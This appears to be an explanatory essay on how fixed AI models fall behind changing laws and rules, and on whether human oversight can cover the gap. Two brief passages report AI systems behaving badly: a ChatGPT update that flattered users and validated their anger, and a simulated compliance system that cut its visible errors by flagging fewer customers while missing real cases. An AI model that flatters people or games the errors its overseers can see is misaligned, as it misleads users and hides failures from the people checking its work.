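# Fixed AI models under changing rules: retraining lag and what human oversight can do about it

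## Why deployed models stay fixed while rules change

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. A simple risk score may have a few dozen of them, and a large language model has billions. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by working through past examples and adjusting them step by step until the model's outputs come close to the recorded answers. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes the goal of training as generalisation, meaning accurate outputs on new cases rather than a memory of the old ones. Deployment begins when an organisation starts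 using the trained model on live cases.

A model's parameters usually stop changing once it is deployed. It can score a million loan applications without any of them changing. But the rules keep changing. For example, a legislature might raise an income limit, a financial supervisor might reinterpret what counts as ownership, or a hospital might decide to admit a different group of patients. Each of these is a policy change, meaning a change in a law, regulation, official guideline or organisational rule that bears on the decisions a model informs. Until somebody intervenes, the model keeps producing outputs that fit the old rule.

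*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that laws and policies increasingly require human oversight of running AI systems. One argument for oversight is that people can adopt a new rule immediately, while a model stays the same until its next update. This argument depends on several assumptions, and the rest of this background mostly distinguishes between them.

### Why models do not learn from the cases they handle

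Mathematically, a deployed model could keep learning from new cases. *When to Retrain* (2026), a simulation study of update schedules, compares a model that receives a small correction after every case whose true answer arrives with one that stays frozen between explicit retrains, in which its parameters are fitted again on newer data. The study calls the frozen arrangement "the common production pattern". In medicine, the term is "locked", which the US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* applies to a model that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Most deployed medical AI remains effectively locked, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer care.

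Updating a model can break things that worked, which is one reason for caution. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared six pairs of older and newer open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Every newer version scored higher on average, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but each also got some questions wrong that its predecessor had got right, an error called a negative flip. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older model gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. In five of the pairs, the older versions each solved between 121 and 296 of a set of programming problems, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of those. No single warning sign predicted the flips across tasks. These were small models, and a new release differs from a refit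 of a hospital risk score on last year's patients, so the rates will not apply elsewhere. Refitting probably carries the same hazard, though, since it can change outputs on cases that nobody meant to affect.

Testing before release catches some of this damage. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document classifier that rejects a retrained candidate if it does worse on a fixed set of reference cases, which are never used for training. But tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway, found that the model flattered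 users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

A policy change makes the testing problem worse because the reference cases carry answers that were right under the old rule. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated credit-compliance system. When the release test used past cases with their old answers, it rejected every proposed adaptation to the new rule, including correct ones. The remedy was to relabel the stored cases under the new rule, which requires a person to write that rule in executable form. If that person makes a mistake, the system will adapt to the wrong rule.

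Models also stay fixed because updating them can require regulatory approval. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, does not allow a device to learn while in use. If retraining on new data makes a statistically significant difference to performance, it counts as a major change and needs a new submission. An update worth making is therefore quite likely to need approval. European device law requires a new conformity assessment for any significant algorithm change, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* suggests that the lack of clear provisions for self-learning systems may push manufacturers to freeze their models. In an early discussion paper, the FDA observed that the algorithms it had cleared were typically locked and that changes to them would likely need review before marketing.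 It has since created a route for manufacturers to specify some modifications in advance.

Some owners deliberately keep a model fixed so that its results stay comparable. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) holds three sets of parameters constant in a model that fills gaps in employment statistics, because monthly retraining would alter the historical series for reasons unrelated to the new data. A change of definition, however, requires full reprocessing and a new version. In medicine, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) similarly point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that an audit comparing hospitals needs one standard adjustment for how sick their patients are.

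More often, I think it is fair to say, the obstacle is duller.

Jenkins and colleagues list a lack of funding, software, expertise and suitable new data among the reasons why hospitals rarely use models that update continuously. The second version of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery, came about 13 years after the first, while QRISK, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, is updated every year. Outside medicine, retraining takes computing power and engineering effort and risks disrupting a working service, and *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that teams often retrain on a fixed schedule or when a measure of change crosses a preset threshold.

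### Drift and retraining lag

Drift is a growing mismatch between what a model learned and the cases it now receives or their correct answers. The cases can change, as when a bank starts to attract younger borrowers, which is called covariate shift. The correct answer for the same case can also change, which is called concept drift. A new eligibility rule causes concept drift directly, and may also cause covariate shift if newly eligible people begin to apply.

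Afdideh and colleagues note that software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but repairing concept drift typically requires cases with known correct answers, which are costly to obtain. The files that arrive the day after a rule change may look just like the previous day's, in which case a monitor that checks only the inputs would not detect the change.

Drift also varies in its timing, and *When to Retrain* simulates abrupt, gradual and recurring drift. A statute that takes effect on a set date most resembles abrupt drift, while a clinical guideline that doctors adopt over several months most resembles gradual drift.

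Retraining lag is the time from a change in the world to the use of a model that reflects it. Jenkins and colleagues use a related term, data-action latency, for the time between a change in the data and a reaction to it. For a policy change, the lag should be measured from an earlier point, because the rule can take effect before any data show it. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) put the delay at hours to weeks, but they assert that range without measuring it and count only from when someone detects the drift. The contrast with EuroSCORE's 13 years mainly shows that a single figure for the lag would tell readers little.

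Language models also have a knowledge cutoff, a date after which there is little or no training data. A law passed after the cutoff is absent from the model's parameters, even if the model can accurately describe the law that the new one replaced.

### What can change without retraining

"Fixed" describes the parameters. It does not describe the whole system, and an organisation has several quicker ways to change what comes out.

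The simplest adjustment is to move a threshold. A bank that refuses applicants whose predicted risk exceeds 10% can lower that cutoff to 8% in an afternoon. Recalibration adjusts the model's output probabilities to match current outcome rates, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares three ways of running a loan model first trained on loans issued before 2010: leaving it alone, recalibrating it periodically, and retraining it on a rolling three-year window. The recalibration method in that study corrects the probabilities but does not change the ranking of cases, which limits its use when policy changes. If a new law makes a previously irrelevant fact decisive, some applicants should be ranked differently, but neither a new threshold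 nor this kind of recalibration will reorder them.

A rule added in a few lines of ordinary code, before or after the model, can change the outcome for every application of a certain type, whatever the model's score. With a language model, staff can rewrite the prompt, which is the text instructions the model receives, or use retrieval, which gives it current documents to read when it answers. Afdideh and colleagues class both as context injection, which does not modify the model's weights.

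Akhtyamov's simulation illustrates how far such edits reach. The compliance check initially flags a customer when a name search returns a relevant hit and an ownership stake is at least 25%. The supervisor then reinterprets the rule. In some runs the threshold rises to 30, 40 or 50%, which requires changing only one number. In others certain kinds of hit stop counting, so a clause can simply be deleted. In the hardest version the 25% applies to the effective stake along a chain of companies, so someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of the customer has an effective stake of 24% and is not flagged. No edit to the old check could express that rule, so the system had to switch to a different check that Akhtyamov had already placed in its library.

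Quick edits can also do damage. The simulated analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the misses. When the system accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors, it often reduced them by flagging fewer customers, and in 49 of 90 runs it missed more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. The data were synthetic and no language model was used, so the experiment tests the logic of the safeguard, not how well any real system finds the right edit. Akhtyamov also concedes that this approach cannot teach a system anything its instructions and components cannot express.

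A rented model may not stay fixed, even if the organisation using it does nothing. Many organisations rent a language model from a provider and reach it only through a name in their software. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the provider may already have changed the model behind that name, in which case an earlier audit describes a model no longer in use. Organisations that hold and run the weights themselves do not have this problem. For those that rent, there is no reason to expect the provider's change to coincide with a new rule in their own field.

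### Case review and system-level intervention

Human oversight means that people monitor a model and have the authority to correct, override or stop it. They can act on a single decision or on the whole system, and these two kinds of action require different resources.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system in which one component transcribes applicants and another evaluates them. The transcription is less accurate for some applicants, so their evaluations may be unfair. In case review, a person handling one application ignores the automated evaluation and judges the applicant independently. In system-level intervention, a person responsible for the system stops the evaluation component, so it no longer scores anyone.

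Reviewing cases individually takes effort in proportion to the number affected. Reviewers also need discretion, the authority to judge how a rule applies to a case. If the organisation expects them to follow the model's score, knowing the new rule helps little. A system-level change can correct thousands of decisions at once, but the person who spots the problem may not have the authority to make it. OpenAI had that authority when a ChatGPT update went wrong in April 2025. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous model on the Monday, which took around 24 hours. This worked because the update had caused the problem. Restoring an earlier model would not help after a change in the law, because that version would not reflect the new law any better than the current one.

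The two can also work together. Escalation sends a case from the model to a person, and a manager can lower the threshold for escalation while the model is out of date, so that human reviewers see more cases. Wang and Rachev build their theory around this adjustment and the difficulty it creates. Demand for reviewers rises just when the model is least reliable, but review capacity, the number of cases the available reviewers can decide in a given time, stays the same.

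### The claim in five premises

The claim that human oversight can cover the gap holds only if all of the following do.

1. **The model stays fixed between updates.** Technical descriptions and regulators' requirements bear on this. They support it for most deployed models as far as the parameters go, with the exceptions of rented models and systems that learn in use.

2. **Rules change in the meantime, in ways that alter the right output.** Plenty of amendments make no difference to a given model's decisions. Theory can specify which ones should. Records of a model's performance before and after a dated policy change show whether the harm appears in practice, and tests of language models on amended rules do the same for systems that answer in text.

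3. **Repair takes long enough to matter.** This depends on the delay, on how many cases pass through during it, and on whether a threshold, an added rule or a new document would have done the job sooner. Legal texts set out the approvals an update needs, and surveys of the people who maintain models can put numbers on the wait.

4. **Overseers learn of the change before the model reflects it.** It is easy to assume this one. But a caseworker may hear of new guidance months late, or hear of it and carry on as before, and an agency may take years to rewrite its own manual. Field studies of how quickly professionals and institutions take up new rules are the evidence to look for.

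5. **Overseers have the time, authority and skill to act on it.** Queueing theory addresses the time. Experiments address the skill, in particular automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should count against it. Case reports of what staff did while a model was out of date bear on authority, and on resilience, the ability of an organisation to keep working acceptably when conditions go beyond what it planned for.

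## What theory says happens when a rule changes under a fitted model

Statisticians describe the cases a model meets with a joint probability distribution. Let x stand for the facts the model receives about a case, such as an applicant's income, and let y stand for the correct answer, such as "eligible" or "not eligible". The distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and it splits into two factors:

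P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The first factor, P(x), describes how often each set of facts appears among the cases. The second, P(y|x), is the probability of each answer for a case with those facts. Training a classifier means estimating the second factor from past cases, and deployment freezes the estimate. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), and concept drift is a change in P(y|x). The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) also calls these virtual drift and real drift, respectively.

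If only P(x) changes, a model that was right about every kind of case stays right, although an imperfect one may now be applied to many cases of a kind that was rare in its training data. If P(y|x) changes, even a perfect model becomes wrong about some cases. A policy change can cause either, because it can redefine the correct answer, lead people to behave differently, or alter how an organisation records the facts.

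### When the law redefines the correct answer

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide claims for a low-income benefit. The model learned from decisions made when the income limit was 1,500 a month, and it makes no mistakes under that limit. Of the 1,000 people who apply each working day, 600 earn under 1,500, 150 earn between 1,500 and 1,800, and 250 earn more than 1,800. Then the legislature raises the limit to 1,800.

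The same people apply with the same incomes, so P(x) has not changed. But for the 150 people in the middle band, the correct answer has changed from "refuse" to "grant". The model still refuses them, so its accuracy immediately falls from 100% to 85%, and it now refuses one in five of the 750 people who are entitled to the benefit. If 60 working days pass before the office starts using a corrected model, the old one will have wrongly refused 9,000 applications.

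The total damage is the number of cases per day, times the share whose correct answer changed, times the lag in days. A two-day lag would have cut the damage to 300 refusals. An amendment that changed no applicant's correct answer would do no damage, however long the lag.

A line of code that grants every claim from applicants earning under 1,800 would fix this. Changing the probability cutoff for approval might not, because a model whose predictions were near-certain under the old rule gives an applicant earning 1,600 the same near-zero chance of being eligible as one earning 3,000.

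The problem is harder when the new law depends on a fact the model never receives. Suppose the legislature also excludes people with large savings, but the application form has never asked about savings. Two applicants with identical forms can then deserve different answers, and retraining on the existing fields cannot tell them apart. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) identifies such missing variables as a reason changes in P(y|x) are common in tabular data, which is data laid out in rows and columns like a benefits office's files.

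### When people behave differently or records change

A higher limit also gives more people a reason to apply, which changes P(x). If 100 more people from the middle band apply each day, the model wrongly refuses 250 applicants a day instead of 150.

Behaviour can move P(y|x) as well, especially when y is a future event rather than a legal status. After a bail reform, for example, courts release different defendants on different terms, so a defendant with the same file may have a different chance of returning to court. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of in vitro fertilisation. European clinics came under pressure to transfer fewer embryos per treatment, and better freezing technology led them to store more for later. A couple with the same age and medical history may therefore have a different chance of a birth than an older model predicts.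 A large enough shift in care can make a model dangerous. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* makes this point about a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most patients were vaccinated.

Changes in how data is recorded are easier to overlook, because the eligibility law and people's circumstances can stay the same. Suppose the benefits office redesigns its form to ask for take-home pay, while the limit of 1,500 still applies to pay before tax. An applicant who earns 1,600 before tax and 1,400 after tax is now recorded as earning 1,400, so the model wrongly grants the claim.

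To see which factor has moved, let z be the true facts and x the record of them. If the record adds nothing to the true facts, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|z) P(z|x), summed over the possible facts z.

The law, P(y|z), stays the same, but a given entry on the form now has a different probability of reflecting a given set of facts, P(z|x), and so P(y|x) changes. The mix of entries, P(x), usually changes too, since everyone's recorded income has dropped.

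*An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how this problem arose in hospitals when health systems introduced new diagnosis codes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Models trained on the older codes performed worse from 2020 onwards because the frequency of the codes and the relationships between them had changed. The pandemic also changed patients and care, so this case does not isolate the effect of changing how diagnoses are recorded. A study that Jenkins and colleagues cite comes closer. It found that changing how clinicians measured a model's inputs caused miscalibration in nine real examples.

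### What drift monitors can miss

Many organisations watch for drift by comparing the inputs arriving now with the inputs in the training data. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts cases into groups and adds up, over all the groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a common industry rule of thumb that treats an index value above 0.2 as drift. When the benefits limit rises, the three income groups keep their shares of 60%, 15% and 25%, so the index is exactly zero.

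Watching the model's outputs does not reveal the rule change either. Every output is computed from x, so if the distribution of x stays the same, so do the distributions of scores, confidence levels and refusals. The benefits model refuses 40% of applicants both before and after the change.

Solozobov demonstrated the problem on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, spanning 11 years. When he altered the borrowers' features, the index for those features rose by as much as 1.84. When he altered only the correct answers, all four of his monitors showed exactly zero change in every period. None of the monitors uses the answers, so the design guaranteed this result. The experiment confirms the logic but does not estimate how often such drift occurs.

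*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a detector without correct answers can still catch a change in P(y|x) if P(x) moves at the same time. Even when a policy change moves both, P(x) may not move enough to trigger an alarm. If 100 extra people from the middle band apply each day, the shares become about 55%, 23% and 23%, and the index is roughly 0.04. That is far below the usual alarm level, although the model is wrongly refusing 250 people a day. Harmless changes can also set off many alarms. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant and none of the changes mattered to the business.

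Some monitors compare the answers of two models and raise an alarm when they differ. If both models learned the old limit, they will keep agreeing after it changes, and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

A more reliable method is to have people work out the correct answers for a sample of recent cases, which *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes as more practical than labelling every case. In the benefits example, a reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen files a day has about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong decision on the first day. This works only if the reviewer applies the new limit, because a reviewer who has not heard of the change will find no errors.

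Unlike most other drift, policy changes are usually announced, so an office that follows the legislation doesn't need a statistical detector to learn that the limit has moved. It still needs checked cases to find out how many decisions the change affects and whether a repair has worked. Monitoring the inputs can also show unannounced side effects, such as a large change in who applies.

Errors in the applicants' favour are harder to find. Suppose the limit falls from 1,800 to 1,500, and the model, which learned the old limit, now wrongly grants 150 claims a day. If it had wrongly refused 150 claims a day instead, and one in ten of those applicants had appealed, the office would have received 15 extra appeals a day. That is enough to leave a small appeals team with a backlog, but also enough for someone to notice a pattern. People who wrongly receive money have little reason to complain, and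 many will not know about the mistake. The error can last until someone audits the granted claims, and by then the office may be asking thousands of people for repayment.

### When the correct answers arrive late

In machine learning, a label is the recorded correct answer for a case. A detector that tracks a model's error rate can pick up any change in P(y|x) that affects enough cases, but it has to wait for labels. According to Solozobov, labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive in fraud detection, because customers must dispute payments and banks must investigate. In consumer credit they take 12 to 36 months, because a lender does not know whether a borrower will repay until the loan ends. *STUDD* (2021), which proposes a detector that needs no labels, notes that labels may also arrive for only some cases, or never.

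If the benefits office learns the correct answer to each claim after 90 working days, the model will have made about 13,500 wrong refusals by the time the first one shows up in the office's records.

Retraining on recent data may then take longer than expected to correct the model. Suppose the office refits the model every day on the latest 250 working days of labelled cases. At first, nearly all the examples from the middle band carry the old answer, "refuse". A model that gives the more common answer will keep refusing these applicants until more than half of the examples carry the new one, which takes another 125 working days after the first new labels arrive. With a label delay of D days and a training window of W days, the correction arrives after about D + W/2 days. In this example, that is 215 working days and some 32,000 wrong refusals.

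Jenkins and colleagues describe a more gradual version of the same effect. If a disease becomes steadily more common over five years and a model learns from all five, its predictions fit the middle of the period and not the end.

The office can avoid the wait by relabelling its old cases under the new limit, the remedy Akhtyamov used in the credit-compliance simulation. It can do this on the day the law passes because the old files record each applicant's income, but it could not do so for a law about savings, which the files do not record. People can often work out a legal status from the file, but they usually have to wait to observe a future event. A lender, for example, cannot relabel past loans to show how borrowers would have repaid under a new bankruptcy law.

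Labels can also be wrong. If the office counts every refusal as correct unless the applicant successfully appeals, and only one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, then about 90% of the new examples from the middle band will still be labelled "refuse". Retraining on them would preserve the error indefinitely. Jenkins and colleagues, citing earlier work, raise the general concern that a model in use can alter the data later used to judge its performance.

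### The Lucas critique

Economists have been arguing about changed behaviour for half a century. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), attacked the way his colleagues used statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Their models had the form

next state of the economy = F(current state, policy, θ, random shocks)

where θ is a set of parameters fitted to past data. To evaluate a new tax, economists put the tax into the formula and kept θ as it was. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, and that those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. If λ describes the government's policy rule, then θ is really θ(λ), and changing the rule changes the parameters. A relation that economists estimate under one policy therefore need not hold under another.

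His example of an investment tax credit shows how large the problem can be. The credit lowers the price a firm pays for new machinery. If firms believe the credit is permanent, they expect next year's buyers to get the same discount, so a machine's resale value falls along with its price and the firm saves only on interest and wear. If firms think the credit will end by next year, they expect a machine bought at a discount now to be worth its full price then, which gives them a strong reason to buy now.

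In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the annual cost of capital, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, p is the chance that a credit in force continues next year, and q is the chance that an absent one appears. Lucas set r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15. A credit that firms never expected and now believe to be permanent (p = 1, q = 0) gives 0.29. A credit that comes and goes constantly (p = 0, q = 1) gives 1.99, about seven times as much. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then present for one, the effect is about 4.5 times the permanent one. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, whose study Lucas regarded as conditional forecasting at its best, had implicitly assumed permanence. Lucas admitted that his figures depended on firms adjusting their investment within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay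 to reduce the 4.5 somewhat.

In the earlier notation, x is the credit and y is the investment that follows. The same x leads to a different y because firms expect a different future, even though their technology and aims have not changed.

Lucas thought his conclusion about fitted models mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting. He observed that forecasters already coped with drifting parameters by shifting a model's intercept whenever its recent errors ran in one direction, which is close to what recalibration does today. But he warned that some policies make the parameters jump immediately, such as a tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. He also thought people's responses were easiest to predict when a government announced a rule change and everyone understood it. When policy shifts without explanation, people work it out gradually, and outsiders cannot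 predict how their behaviour will change in the meantime.

Economists dispute how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) describes the conflicting tests. Jesper Lindé concluded in 2001 that a standard test could not detect the problem in samples of realistic size. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had only modest importance for models of monetary policy, and he doubted that weak tests explained the result. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites another defence of fitted models from Eric Leeper and Tao Zha. They argue that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, and that the old relations hold until it does.

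That defence works better for a central bank that nudges an interest rate than for a benefits office that advertises a new limit. Someone who earns 1,850 might cut their hours to qualify under a limit of 1,800. Under the old limit of 1,500, the same cut would have gained them nothing, so the office's past data show little or no sign of this response. *Predictive economics* (2025) applies the critique to machine learning, warning that models which ignore structural relationships may fail when policy changes, particularly if people adapt strategically.

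### Can causal or structural models carry over?

The usual reply to Lucas is to build models from relations that a policy change does not affect. A structural model represents the causes of an outcome separately, with the policy as one replaceable part. In the benefits office, one component might estimate an applicant's income from payslips, while a separate line of code compares the estimate with the limit. When the limit rises, staff change 1,500 to 1,800 in that line, and the 150 decisions a day are correct immediately.

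In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) simulated economies using dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the path of an economy from assumptions about people's preferences, technology and markets. Xu trained five kinds of predictor on data from one policy and tested them under another. In the simplest economy, where the policy was government spending, their standardised errors under the new policy ranged from about 0.7 to 2.9, although most had been accurate to within a few hundredths on data like their training data. When Xu trained the same predictors on an equal amount of simulated data covering many policies, their errors under the new policy fell to between 0.02 and 0.3.

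The test favored the structural approach in two ways, and Xu acknowledges the first. The new policies lay within the range that the broader training data covered, so the test did not include a kind of policy that was unfamiliar to the predictors. The test economy also obeyed the same equations as the model that generated the training data, which no real economy will do exactly. Xu lists brittleness to wrong assumptions as the main weakness of DSGE models.

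The benefit of broader training was also uneven. In three other economies, the new policy kept conditions within the range the predictors had been trained on. Their errors were already small, at 0.16 to 0.28, and broader training made some of the more flexible predictors slightly worse. A fitted model can therefore stay accurate after a rule changes if conditions remain within its training range.

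Evidence from real data is less encouraging for causal models. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used only features that cause the outcome with models that used every available feature. They trained each model in one domain and tested it in another, on 16 tasks in areas including health, employment and social benefits. The models with all the features were more accurate in both domains on every task. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain.

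*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several supposedly causal features had changed their relation to the outcome between domains, while some non-causal features had stayed stable. On this reading, the study did not test causal models under the conditions where theory says they should carry over. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less useful to someone choosing a model, who cannot easily tell in advance which relations will stay stable. A move between domains also differs from a change of rule, so the result does not settle how causal models would perform after a rule change.

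Economists have had the same difficulty with models built specifically to survive policy changes. Vansteenberghe reports that Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested models in which people look ahead, the kind that Lucas's argument favours, across known breaks in monetary policy. Some were less stable than older, purely backward-looking models. Vansteenberghe also quotes a principle from Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard that past policy changes can refute the claim that a relation survives such changes, but for future changes the claim "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

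The designers foresaw that the income limit might change, so they kept it in its own line of code, and the benefits office can adopt a new limit by editing that line. But if a new law counts savings for the first time, someone has to redesign the form, collect the missing facts and write a new rule. Until that work is finished, the office will need another way to decide claims.

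## What theory says people can contribute during the gap

The obvious stopgap is to have staff decide the affected claims. Social scientists and engineers debated what people add to a system of fixed rules long before anyone used machine learning to decide benefit claims, and not all of their conclusions were encouraging.

### Judgment in a single case

The classic account of discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a work of political science about teachers, police officers, judges, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens. Senior officials set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but front-line staff decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Lipsky argued that their individual decisions add up to the policy citizens experience.

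Lipsky doubted that agencies could remove this discretion. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions, and no manual could tell a police officer how to handle every hostile encounter. People also want courts and schools to respond to individual circumstances. Discretion is also politically useful because it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them, which adds to the legitimacy of the welfare state.

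Front-line staff were also used to changing rules. Lipsky wrote that the regulations in most public welfare departments were encyclopedic and yet "constantly being changed". Zacka (2018), who did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States, described the directives that reach such agencies as often vague, ambiguous and conflicting.

But Lipsky concluded that, with so many shifting rules, nobody could expect workers to follow more than the most basic eligibility requirements. This should worry anyone who relies on staff to apply a new law. Caseworkers would probably apply a new income limit, since that is a very basic requirement, but they might not read a new method of averaging irregular earnings.

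*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) extended the theory to software that makes decisions about people. It mainly argues that a person who meets a novel case can reconsider what the rule is for and adjust their understanding of it before deciding. A trained model applies the boundary it has already learned, and at best somebody corrects it afterwards, often only because the decision was wrong.

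They illustrate this with Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photos, the company exempted such photos. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exemption applied if the baby was not actually feeding, or if the person at the breast was an older child or an adult. They worked out the answers as the photos arrived. The software that Facebook later used to detect nudity could not do this, because its training had already determined how it would treat each photo.

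This theory deals with unfamiliar cases, but a policy change mostly applies a new rule to familiar ones. An application from someone who earns 1,600 a month would give a caseworker no reason to stop and think, so the caseworker's advantage over the model depends on having heard that the limit is now 1,800.

Rethinking a rule is useful when the new law leaves something open. Suppose an applicant earns 1,200 in some months and 2,400 in others, and the law does not define monthly income. A caseworker can consider what the limit is meant to achieve, choose an interpretation and apply it to that claim. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes an extension of the theory by Pääkkönen and colleagues, who argue that designers should find where uncertainty matters most and cultivate human discretion there. On that view, a caseworker should handle the irregular earner's claim but need not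 handle the claim of the applicant who earns a steady 1,600.

Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that their argument assumes a system that needs feedback or more training before it can change its decisions. A language model that receives the new law in its prompt fits this description less well than the benefits model does, because it can apply the text to the current case, though it may do so incorrectly.

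### Changing the system around the model

David Woods, a researcher in resilience engineering, uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to stretch when events push it past the limits of its plan. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a commentary on his theory, applies the idea to the people who operate technical systems. When a failure is completely new, nobody has prepared a response, so the operators have to improvise one and then change the system until it works again.

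In the benefits office, a manager might borrow caseworkers from another team, suspend automatic refusals for the affected incomes or have someone add a line of code. These steps require authority over the system, and some also require spare staff. Woods's theory assumes that resources are always finite, and an office that keeps every caseworker fully occupied in normal times has little spare capacity when the rules change.

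The definition does not specify how much spare capacity a manager should keep. It is also easier to apply in hindsight, when everyone knows which offices coped.

### How automation can weaken its supervisors

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, made the best-known argument against relying on human backup. In *Ironies of Automation*, she observed that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to automate their job, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks can include taking over when the automatic system fails.

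Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may have become inexperienced. Operators also find it harder to recall how the process behaves when they seldom use that knowledge, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than normal.

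A benefits office could end up in the same position if its newer caseworkers have only confirmed the model's refusals. They may know the new income limit and still struggle to decide a claim from the original documents.

Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which little happens. An organisation that installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a task cannot sensibly ask a person to judge which of the computer's decisions to accept.

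An announced policy change is easier for reviewers to handle than the faults Bainbridge had in mind. The office can tell caseworkers that the model is wrong about incomes between 1,500 and 1,800, so they do not have to spot a rare error among many good decisions. The office can do this only if someone has worked out how the new law affects the model.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. She wanted training to cover general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, and she found it ironic that organisations train people to follow instructions and then depend on them to supply the intelligence. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely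 have to intervene.

She bases her argument on earlier studies, mostly of physical processes that can go wrong in seconds or minutes, and does not measure how much skill a caseworker would lose. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues later used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where the ironies persisted (*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, 2012).

### The objection from inconsistency

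Discretion also lets two caseworkers treat the same claim differently, as Lipsky acknowledged. Heavy caseloads force staff to process people in bulk, and while some find fair ways to do it, others fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Staff may also resist a policy they consider illegitimate. The discretion that lets a caseworker apply the new income limit sensibly also lets them resist it if they think it is too generous.

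Alkhatib and Bernstein add that front-line officials have often used their power to discriminate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that algorithms make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do.

Consistency is worth less when the rule is out of date. The old benefits model consistently refuses everyone who earns between 1,500 and 1,800. Even so, fallible reviewers could make decisions worse if the office sent them the wrong cases.

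Suppose caseworkers know the new limit but get 10% of claims wrong. They will make about 15 mistakes a day if they decide only the 150 affected claims, but about 100 if they decide all 1,000, mostly on claims that the model would have handled correctly. At a 15% error rate, reviewing every claim would produce as many mistakes as leaving the outdated model alone. The total also wouldn't show any pattern in the mistakes, such as most of them falling on one group of applicants.

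*The ironies of human factors* (2025) answers the objection differently, arguing that variability in how people work is indispensable and that training, procedures and automation would seldom succeed without it. That seems right for the applicant with irregular earnings, whose claim the law does not clearly settle. But the claim of the applicant on a steady 1,600 has one correct answer, so any variation between caseworkers is error.

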